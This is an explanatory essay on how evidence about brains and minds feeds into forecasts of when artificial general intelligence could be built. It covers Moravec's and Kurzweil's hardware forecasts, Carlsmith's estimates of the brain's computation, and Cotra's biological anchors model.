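# What neuroscience, cognitive science and philosophy of mind say about when artificial general intelligence could be built

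## How the study of minds enters a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that performs about as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters call a prediction of its arrival a timeline, and a useful timeline spreads probability over many dates instead of naming one year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky gave such a timeline for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He put the chance at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100, leaving a third for later dates or never. Most discussion has since moved to earlier dates, between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to the retrospective essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

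Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A report by RAND and the Centre for Future Generations (2025) narrows this to cognitive work, which excludes most manual jobs, and gives a plausible window of 2030 to 2040 or sooner. A stricter definition requires a machine to match the best human professionals, rather than typical ones, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

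The choice of definition can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the median date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

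Other definitions come from computer scientists who study intelligence itself. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scored an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Their measure doesn't specify a human-level score, so it gives forecasters no threshold for AGI. François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills from little experience. A machine that had learned thousands of skills from enormous amounts of data could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still score poorly on Chollet's measure.

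### Four uses of evidence about minds

Neuroscience studies the cells of the nervous system, their connections, and how their activity produces perception, memory and movement. Cognitive science studies abilities such as reasoning and language, largely by treating the mind as an information processor. Philosophy of mind concerns what mental states are and whether anything other than a brain could have them. None of these fields is meant to predict technology, but forecasters borrow from them in four ways. The borrowed evidence can often move a forecast date in only one direction, either earlier or later.

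A *sufficiency bound* is evidence that a given amount of something is enough for general intelligence, though less might do. For example, a person grows into a competent adult on the computation that one brain performs in a few decades, so that much computation, used as the brain uses it, must be enough. Such a bound can justify an earlier forecast for someone who had assumed a larger requirement, but it can't justify a later one, because engineers may find a method that needs less. People often mistakenly treat the brain's figure as a minimum that computers must reach before AGI can exist.

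Karnofsky defends brain-based estimates on these terms. They support claims such as "it would be surprising if this had not happened by 2100", but they do not identify the most likely year. The bound is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only computing power. Developers with ample computing power might still lack the training data, or a way to let a machine practise a hard task many times.

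A *necessity claim* holds that general intelligence requires a particular ingredient. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues for several, including that a system's symbols must connect to things in the world and not merely to other symbols. If a necessity claim is true, it makes the expected date of AGI later when the ingredient is missing and leaves it unchanged when developers already have the ingredient, but it never makes the date earlier.

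Accepting a strong necessity claim can push a forecast of AGI back by about two decades. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion partly by whether experts think current methods are enough. Those who think they are, with incremental improvements, tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the basis of current systems) will hit fundamental limits point to the 2050s or later.

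Tests of human ability give forecasters a *measure of remaining distance* to AGI. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests for machines from a standard psychological theory that divides human cognition into ten broad domains. GPT-4 scored 27 percent of the level of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 percent. Such a score can lead forecasters to expect AGI sooner if it is higher than they had assumed, or later if it is lower. To estimate a year, they must also assume how fast scores will rise. Sarma and colleagues warn that a system ahead of people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the last 20 percent contains.

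Finally, philosophers and logicians offer *arguments that AGI is possible or impossible*. One well-known argument starts from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, and concludes that the human intellect can do things that no machine can. A sound argument that AGI is impossible would move all of a forecaster's probability to "never", while a sound argument that it is possible would only rule out one reason for saying "never", without showing whether AGI is ten years or a thousand years away.

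### One working example

All four uses rely on the fact that the human brain, a physical object of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, has general intelligence. This proves that the laws of nature allow such an object, but it does not show whether people can build one or how long that would take.

Human intelligence is also a sample of one, as Bakshi stresses, so nobody can tell which of its features matter. Someone who had seen only birds fly might reasonably conclude that flight needs feathers, until they saw bats or insects. There is no known second example of general intelligence to compare with ours. Human beings have bodies, childhoods, emotions and a shared culture, and any of these could be essential or an accident of evolution. Bakshi proposes keeping a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, not just the human kind. That is the right test, but without a second example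 it can only be applied by argument. Necessity claims in general have this weakness. It affects sufficiency bounds less, because one example is enough to show that something can be done.

### What would have to be copied

How much the example helps depends on how closely engineers must follow it. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any information-processing system. The *task* is what the system computes and why, the *algorithm* is the procedure it follows, and the *hardware* is the physical material that carries out the procedure. In the case of addition, the task is to find the sum of two numbers. One algorithm works column by column and carries the tens, and another counts up from the larger number. Either can run on gears, transistors or a child's fingers.

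A forecaster who thinks that engineers must reproduce the brain's hardware in detail will look at progress in scanning and simulating neurons. A forecaster who thinks that engineers need the brain's algorithms will watch for discoveries in neuroscience. If engineers only need to match the brain at the level of the task, neither kind of progress may matter much, and the forecaster can look at computing power and training methods instead. Much of the long dispute over whether anyone must understand the mind before building one is about which of these levels has to be matched.

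The idea that something other than neurons could do the same job has a philosophical basis in *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state injury typically causes and that in turn produces distress and avoidance, so a creature without human nerves could be in pain. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different materials can realise the same kind of state. If functionalism is right, the existence proof that brains provide largely applies to computers too. Its being wrong would matter less for timelines than one might expect, because AGI is a matter of performance. A critic who denies that a computer could ever feel pain can still expect it to do a lawyer's job, and has grounds for a later date only if the missing property turns out to be necessary for the work.

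Less optimistic arguments about AGI also use multiple realisability. Bakshi draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's use of it to argue that general intelligence has requirements at separate levels, such as the evolutionary and the legal, and that no single advance in computer architecture could meet them all.

*Running* a system also differs from *training* it. Running means using the finished system, and the relevant quantity is how many operations the hardware must perform each second. Forecasters usually count these operations in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training is the earlier process in which the system learns, which Karnofsky describes as a massive amount of trial and error, and the relevant quantity is the total number of operations. A developer may be able to afford one and not the other. The first well-known attempts to predict from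 the brain when AI would arrive were mostly about running a system.

### Dating AI by the hardware

Alan Turing made the best-known early forecast. Turing (1950) considered the question of whether machines can think too vague to discuss, and replaced it with an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

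The forecast rested on an argument about what computers can do in principle. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, it can imitate any machine that moves in steps between distinct states. The argument covers the brain only if a machine that moves in such steps can match what the brain does. If one can, the remaining unknowns are how much storage and speed are needed, and what program.

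In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to match the human brain. He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. About a million fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

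In Marr's terms, this is a match at the level of the task. Moravec acknowledges that the estimate, which works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, would probably not be enough to simulate real neurons. It assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. It also assumes that a piece of retina does about as much computing as a piece of brain the same size, which is a large extrapolation from one tissue. As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess hardware was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. The check works only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of a brain's power to chess, which Moravec calls plausible but does not measure.

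Moravec based the date on the price of computing power. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, but Moravec reasoned that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which Moravec expected in the 2020s on past trends. A simple calculation reproduces this estimate. AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, so the target was 200,000 times higher, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, the pace Moravec gives for the 1980s, the computing power available to AI programs would reach the target around 2024.

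The same arithmetic shows that the brain estimate matters little to the answer. If Moravec's estimate had been too low by a factor of a hundred, correcting it would have added fewer than seven doublings, or about ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure about a hundred times higher and arrived at a similar date. He also expected the doublings to speed up. In an article for Scientific American, he wrote that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and was doubling every year by the time of writing. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that a computer would pass a Turing test, a version of the imitation game, by 2029, and that the "singularity", a profound break in human capability, would come at about 2045.

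Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that matching the brain's hardware would not supply the software. Moravec expected the learning to happen on large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots that would receive copies of the result. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected neuroscience to provide the rest. He argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially, so an understanding of the brain's methods would arrive in time. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts reconstructed his argument and found that he predicts fast progress in software but never estimates that progress in years. His argument therefore does not show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

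By a rough calculation, a machine running at Moravec's speed for thirty years would carry out about 10^23 operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives about the same figure for the FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which was a long way from AGI. If Moravec's figure is anywhere near right, a brain's worth of computation is enough only for a learner that uses it as well as a brain does, which GPT-3 did not. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the hardware forecasts, likewise conclude that algorithms, data and training methods seem to matter in their own right.

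Later forecasters kept the brain figures and built more careful models around them, but Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting still "draws heavily on a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives". To expose blind spots and challenge shared assumptions, they recommend bringing in cognitive scientists, econometricians, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems. The recommendation does not mention neuroscientists or philosophers. Their finding is a judgement rather than a count of forecasters by discipline. The review was not systematic, and language models drafted most of its text for the researchers to check and revise. The finding does fit the history, since Moravec was a roboticist and Kurzweil an inventor, and both took their central number from the brain.

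## How much computation the brain performs

Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures for the brain's computing power differed by a factor of about a hundred. Carlsmith (2020) examined the question in much more detail in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimation. He concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his own judgments. His training is in philosophy, and he found no consensus among neuroscientists.

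Carlsmith estimated a speed at which a computer could do any cognitive task that a person can do, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The estimate does not depend on whether the machine would work like a brain. He assumed that the computer has enough memory, and moves data quickly enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Carlsmith's estimate is of an amount of computation that would be enough to do what the brain does, and the minimum could be lower. He compares the brain to the only existing bridge across a river. Someone who counted its bricks could learn that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need far fewer. If the bridge is made of steel, it isn't clear what number of bricks would be equivalent to it, and Carlsmith avoids naming a computing speed equivalent to the brain for the same reason.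 One of his advisers, the computer scientist Paul Christiano, expected that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but if it is right, the amount of computation the brain performs would be near the minimum for a machine that had to do everything people can do.

### Counting the brain's signals

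Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, receive signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When a neuron's voltage passes a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down an output fibre that meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike reaching a synapse typically releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire.

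Carlsmith's *mechanistic method* estimates how much computation it would take to model the signals that brain cells send each other. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith estimates that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Many earlier estimates assumed rates of 10 or 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith prefers the lower rate because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally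 consumes.

In the simplest model, each synapse has a strength, or weight, and an arriving spike adds that weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This addition takes one FLOP. In a real synapse the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that computing this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and other complications. The lowest estimate of spikes per second, at 1 FLOP each, gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and the highest, at 100 FLOP each, gives 10^17 FLOP/s.

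A model must also compute when each neuron fires. One method, used by the units in artificial neural networks, is to add up the inputs and pass on the total if it is positive. At one FLOP every hundredth of a second, this takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane, takes about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the first method takes about 10^13 FLOP/s and the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 10^17 FLOP/s.

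Learning requires more computation, because experience changes the strength of synapses. Simple rules for updating a synapse take a few FLOP each time, and the standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith judged that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning too, though he considers this one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. His ranges for synapses, firing and learning match because he started from one FLOP per spike and checked how much a margin of 100 would cover, rather than working out each range independently.

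The overall range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s also assumes that the program computes at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With 1,000 steps a second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the unnecessary updates as an engineering problem, not something the brain's abilities depend on. That is reasonable for an estimate of what is enough in principle, but a real machine might still have to perform them.

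### Scaling up from vision

The *functional method* takes the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate used this method, but his figure of a billion calculations a second for the retina covered only detecting edges and motion. Neuroscientists have since found that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash does not appear, and adapts to changes in lighting.

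Newer models of the retina need much more computation. They are neural networks trained to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. By Carlsmith's rough calculation, a network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) built from recordings of salamander retinas needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and a network by Batty and colleagues (2017), based on primate retinas, needs about 10^8. The human retina has a million ganglion cells, so the totals for the whole retina are 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

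Scaling these totals from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Across this range of ratios, Moravec's figure becomes 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second, and the newer networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence, partly because nobody has shown that networks of this size are necessary. The salamander network uses about 2 x 10^10 FLOP/s to process images of 50 by 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, a program that identifies the main object in a photograph, uses half as much to process ten much larger colour images a second, which supports Carlsmith's caution.

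Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, using the image-recognition program EfficientNet-B2. The program needs 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, which makes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He assumes that the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^12 by the task's share of the brain, 0.01 to 0.1 percent, gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 x 10^17 FLOP/s.

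Carlsmith describes these inputs as "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than name objects, and its activity changes with an animal's movements and its sense of where it is. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Still, the result weakly suggests that the mechanistic range isn't much too low, since only extreme assumptions push the estimate well above 10^17.

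### Limits from energy and communication

The *limit method* is an attempt to derive an upper bound on the brain's computation from physics. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) must release at least k x T x ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. This is because erasure reduces the number of states the computer could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a matching increase in disorder elsewhere.

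At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 x 10^-23 x 310 x 0.69 joules, or roughly 3 x 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 x 10^21 bits a second.

An ordinary computer operation takes in two numbers and produces one. If each number has 8 bits, the operation discards at least 8 bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore perform at most about 10^21 such operations a second. Today's multiplication circuits erase many more bits along the way, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19.

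This is not a strict ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because a computation doesn't have to erase information. In theory, a computer can do a long calculation with very few erasures by keeping enough intermediate results to reverse every step. If the brain worked like this, matching it could take more FLOP/s than an estimate based on its erasures.

Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought this unlikely, because the brain's parts release far more heat than the minimum. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer energy for one bit. Christiano offered a tighter limit based on ATP, the molecule that supplies the brain's energy. The brain uses at most about 2 x 10^20 ATP molecules a second, and Christiano was confident that it needs at least ten to do the equivalent of one FLOP. On that assumption, 2 x 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith finds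 this argument more persuasive than Landauer's principle alone, but it depends on a judgement about how efficient neurons are.

The *communication method*, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses how fast the brain moves information as a clue to how much it computes, since fast processors are of little use if data can't reach them. Christiano estimated that the brain moves less data per second than a V100, an AI chip that can perform 10^14 FLOP/s. If evolution was about as good at designing processors as at designing connections, the brain may compute no more than the V100 does. AI Impacts instead treated each spike arriving at a synapse as a step through a network, and estimated that the brain makes 2 x 10^13 to 6 x 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, and the same ratio would give the brain about 10^16 to 3 x 10^17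 FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked neither estimate, and they differ by a factor of at least 100, which suggests that the method can't yet narrow the range.

### How complicated is a neuron?

Dendrites are the strongest reason to expect a higher figure. They can produce their own spikes, whereas simple models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from living animals and found that dendritic spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendrites are probably doing something useful with them.

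Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that modelling dendrites might still take little computation. Dendrites branch like a tree, so the number of inputs limits the number of places where they can combine and transform signals. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and one final transformation might take 10 more. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own transformation, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Even with a separate transformation for every input, the total would be only about 11 times higher than with a single transformation.

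Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. It assumes that a neuron processes all its inputs at every moment, whereas the mechanistic estimate counts computation only for spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond at his higher firing rate. If a model has to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, it could easily need 100 times more computation than the simple model.

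An experiment with artificial networks suggests that reproducing a neuron's behavior takes much more computation. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) took a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from the cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers and 128 channels, or parallel sets of units, in each layer. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, which suggests that this receptor accounts for most of the difficulty.

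Carlsmith calculates that running the seven-layer network takes about 2 x 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 x 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. He thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that the brain requires that much. He doesn't rely on the estimate, partly because Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a more thorough search would find a smaller network. They also required very precise predictions of voltage and spike timing, and the brain may not depend on such precision.

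A more basic objection is that a system may be hard to predict without being good at computing. For example, a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a real neuron of this type a task that the seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could manage it.

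Multiplying by 10^11 also overestimates the total, because it treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. About 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with comparatively few synapses. Correcting for this could lower the total by a factor of up to about five, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Carlsmith's survey of earlier work includes another estimate of about 10^21 FLOP/s, which the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers published in 2015. Dettmers also counted computations that dendrites might perform, so his figure gives little independent support to the one from Beniaguev and colleagues. If dendrites compute less than these researchers assumed, both figures are too high.

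Scientists also disagree about the role of glia, the brain's other main type of cell, which they long regarded as mere support for neurons. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that some glia in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and then trigger a change in behaviour, so glia seem to do some computing. They probably don't change the estimate much, because the brain has about as many glia as neurons, not ten times as many, as textbooks used to claim. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, the total would roughly double. By one estimate, a glial cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing.

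Neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread across whole groups of cells. These signals clearly affect behaviour, but modelling them probably takes little computation, because they travel slowly and a neuron may need to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of some of these chemicals. Electrical synapses, which link two cells directly, could add more. They are thought to be rare, but a model might have to update each one every millisecond, while an ordinary synapse receives a spike about once a second. One electrical synapse could therefore require as much computation as 1,000 ordinary ones.

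On balance, Carlsmith finds the case for figures below his mechanistic range stronger than the case for figures above it. One reason is redundancy among neurons. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. The brain may need so many cells because each one is unreliable, a problem digital computers don't have.

Carlsmith also applies the mechanistic method to a chip whose workings are understood, the V100. It has about 2 x 10^10 transistors, the tiny switches in its circuits, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its capacity at 2 x 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the real figure of 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way, though we can't tell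 from this comparison by how much.

Engineers could also replace groups of biological parts with something simpler. For example, if a stretch of dendrite responds only when ten neighbouring synapses receive spikes together, a program could check that one condition instead of doing ten separate additions. If whole groups of neurons also work as units, simplifying them could reduce the computation much further. Nobody knows how much of the brain works this way, and it is hard to find out. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change everything, and still could not meaningfully explain how it processed information.

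### Comparison with present machines

Computers in 2020 could already match the estimates that Carlsmith finds most plausible. A V100 cost about $10,000 and performed as many operations a second as Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, if one of Moravec's instructions counts as one FLOP. Ten of them would reach 10^15 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 x 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of the mechanistic range.

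Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the speed that Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough. A data centre with 100,000 of them performs about 10^20 FLOP/s, a thousand times the top of the mechanistic range. Only estimates such as the single-neuron study's 2 x 10^21 are higher. Unless those estimates are right, such a data centre has enough raw speed to run a computation the size of a brain's.

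Speed is only one of the things a computer needs. Carlsmith's figures for a V100 and a brain show how differently the two are built:

| | V100 chip | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s (mechanistic range) |
| Memory | 3 x 10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, at about one byte per synapse |
| Data moved over short distances | 10^12 bytes per second | 10^11 bytes per second |
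| Data moved over long distances | 3 x 10^11 bytes per second | 10^9 bytes per second |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts |

The largest gap is in memory. Storing one byte for each synapse would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s, even if ten were enough for the arithmetic. With H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, it would take about 1,250 to 12,500. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A machine that doesn't copy the brain might need much less memory, for the same reasons that it might need fewer FLOP/s.

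Moving data is a separate limit. The table makes the chip look better than it is, because the brain stores its memories in the same synapses that do the computing, while a chip has to fetch each number from memory before using it. A V100 can perform 100 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A simple model of the brain needs only about one FLOP for each synaptic weight it fetches, so the chip would be idle about 99 percent of the time. At that rate, handling 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second would take 10 to 1,000 V100s, fewer than are needed for memory but up to 100 times as many as are needed for the arithmetic alone.

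The remaining limit is software. Carlsmith (2020) warns in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the research, that creating a system as capable as the brain could be extremely difficult, perhaps prohibitively so, even on a computer fast enough to run it. Developers now produce such software mainly by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. Forecasters therefore had to estimate the computation needed for training, as well as the brain's speed, to predict a date for AGI.

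## From brain measurements to a date: the biological anchors model and its record

Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's report, also asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her model, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), uses the brain's speed to estimate the probability of transformative AI (TAI) for each year. She defined TAI as AI that raises economic growth from roughly 3 percent a year to 30 percent. Most definitions of AGI are easier to meet, since machines could match people at nearly all cognitive tasks for some time before the economy grew that fast.

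The model has four steps:

1. Choose several *biological anchors*. Each is a quantity from biology that serves as a guess at the training compute (the total FLOP used in training) that a transformative system would need with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Give each anchor a weight, which is the probability that it is roughly right.
3. Project three trends: how much a developer will spend on its largest training run, how many FLOP a dollar will buy, and *algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability.
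4. For each year, work out the probability that a developer can afford the required compute.

Forecasters often combine the three trends into one number, *effective compute*, which is the FLOP a developer can afford multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. The forecast date is the year when effective compute passes the requirement.

### A lifetime of computation

The simplest anchor is the computation that a person's brain performs as they grow up. Cotra used 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed that Carlsmith thought would more likely than not be enough. She assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. That gives 10^15 x 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. DeepMind had already used a tenth of that in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

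Cotra doubted that 10^24 FLOP would be enough in practice, and set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher. One reason was that AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution supplied, such as an expectation that objects have edges, which a machine would have to learn during training. Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with natural ones also supported a higher estimate, because the human products tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly to manufacture. Cotra described the factor of a thousand as somewhat arbitrary.

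Cotra then adjusted the lifetime anchor to reflect that no company had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar's training cost only about $1 million, so if 10^23 FLOP or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28 FLOP. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

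### Training a network as large as the brain

Cotra put 65 percent of the weight on three anchors that take only the brain's running speed from biology. They estimate the training from the way artificial neural networks learn:

training FLOP = FLOP per second x seconds per example x number of examples

Cotra assumed that a transformative system would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain's speed, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 designs. With the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, it would have about 3 x 10^14 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimated that the number of training examples a network needs grows as its parameter count to the power of 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the data needed by about 1.7. Her final figures correspond to roughly 10^14 examples.

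The length of each example is the *effective horizon*, which is how long a system must act, at human pace, before anyone can tell whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, while one that learns by trying to write whole novels might have to work for years, at human pace, before getting any.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and divided its possible values into three ranges. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium horizons from 17 minutes to 12 days, and long horizons from 12 days to 32 years. The middle of the medium range is nearly nine hours, or about 3 x 10^4 seconds, which gives 10^16 x 3 x 10^4 x 10^14 = 3 x 10^34 FLOP.

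Cotra argued that training might require long horizons because a transformative system would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training method is far less efficient, and decades of use had not improved it much. Developers might therefore have to train a system to learn, with each training example being the whole process of learning a skill. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years, so she took similar lengths as a starting guess for the horizon.

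Developers might find shortcuts, however. A system can imitate experts, or get immediate feedback from people who know which actions lead to good results later. It can also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, and a typical game lasts about twenty, but it still beat human players because its fast tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

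Most real tasks mix skills of different lengths, and the compute needed for training depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, skills range in length from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case.

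The full list of anchors is as follows:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns roughly as a child does, with an allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with horizons of years | 3 x 10^33 | 10% |
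| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting hours or days | 3 x 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
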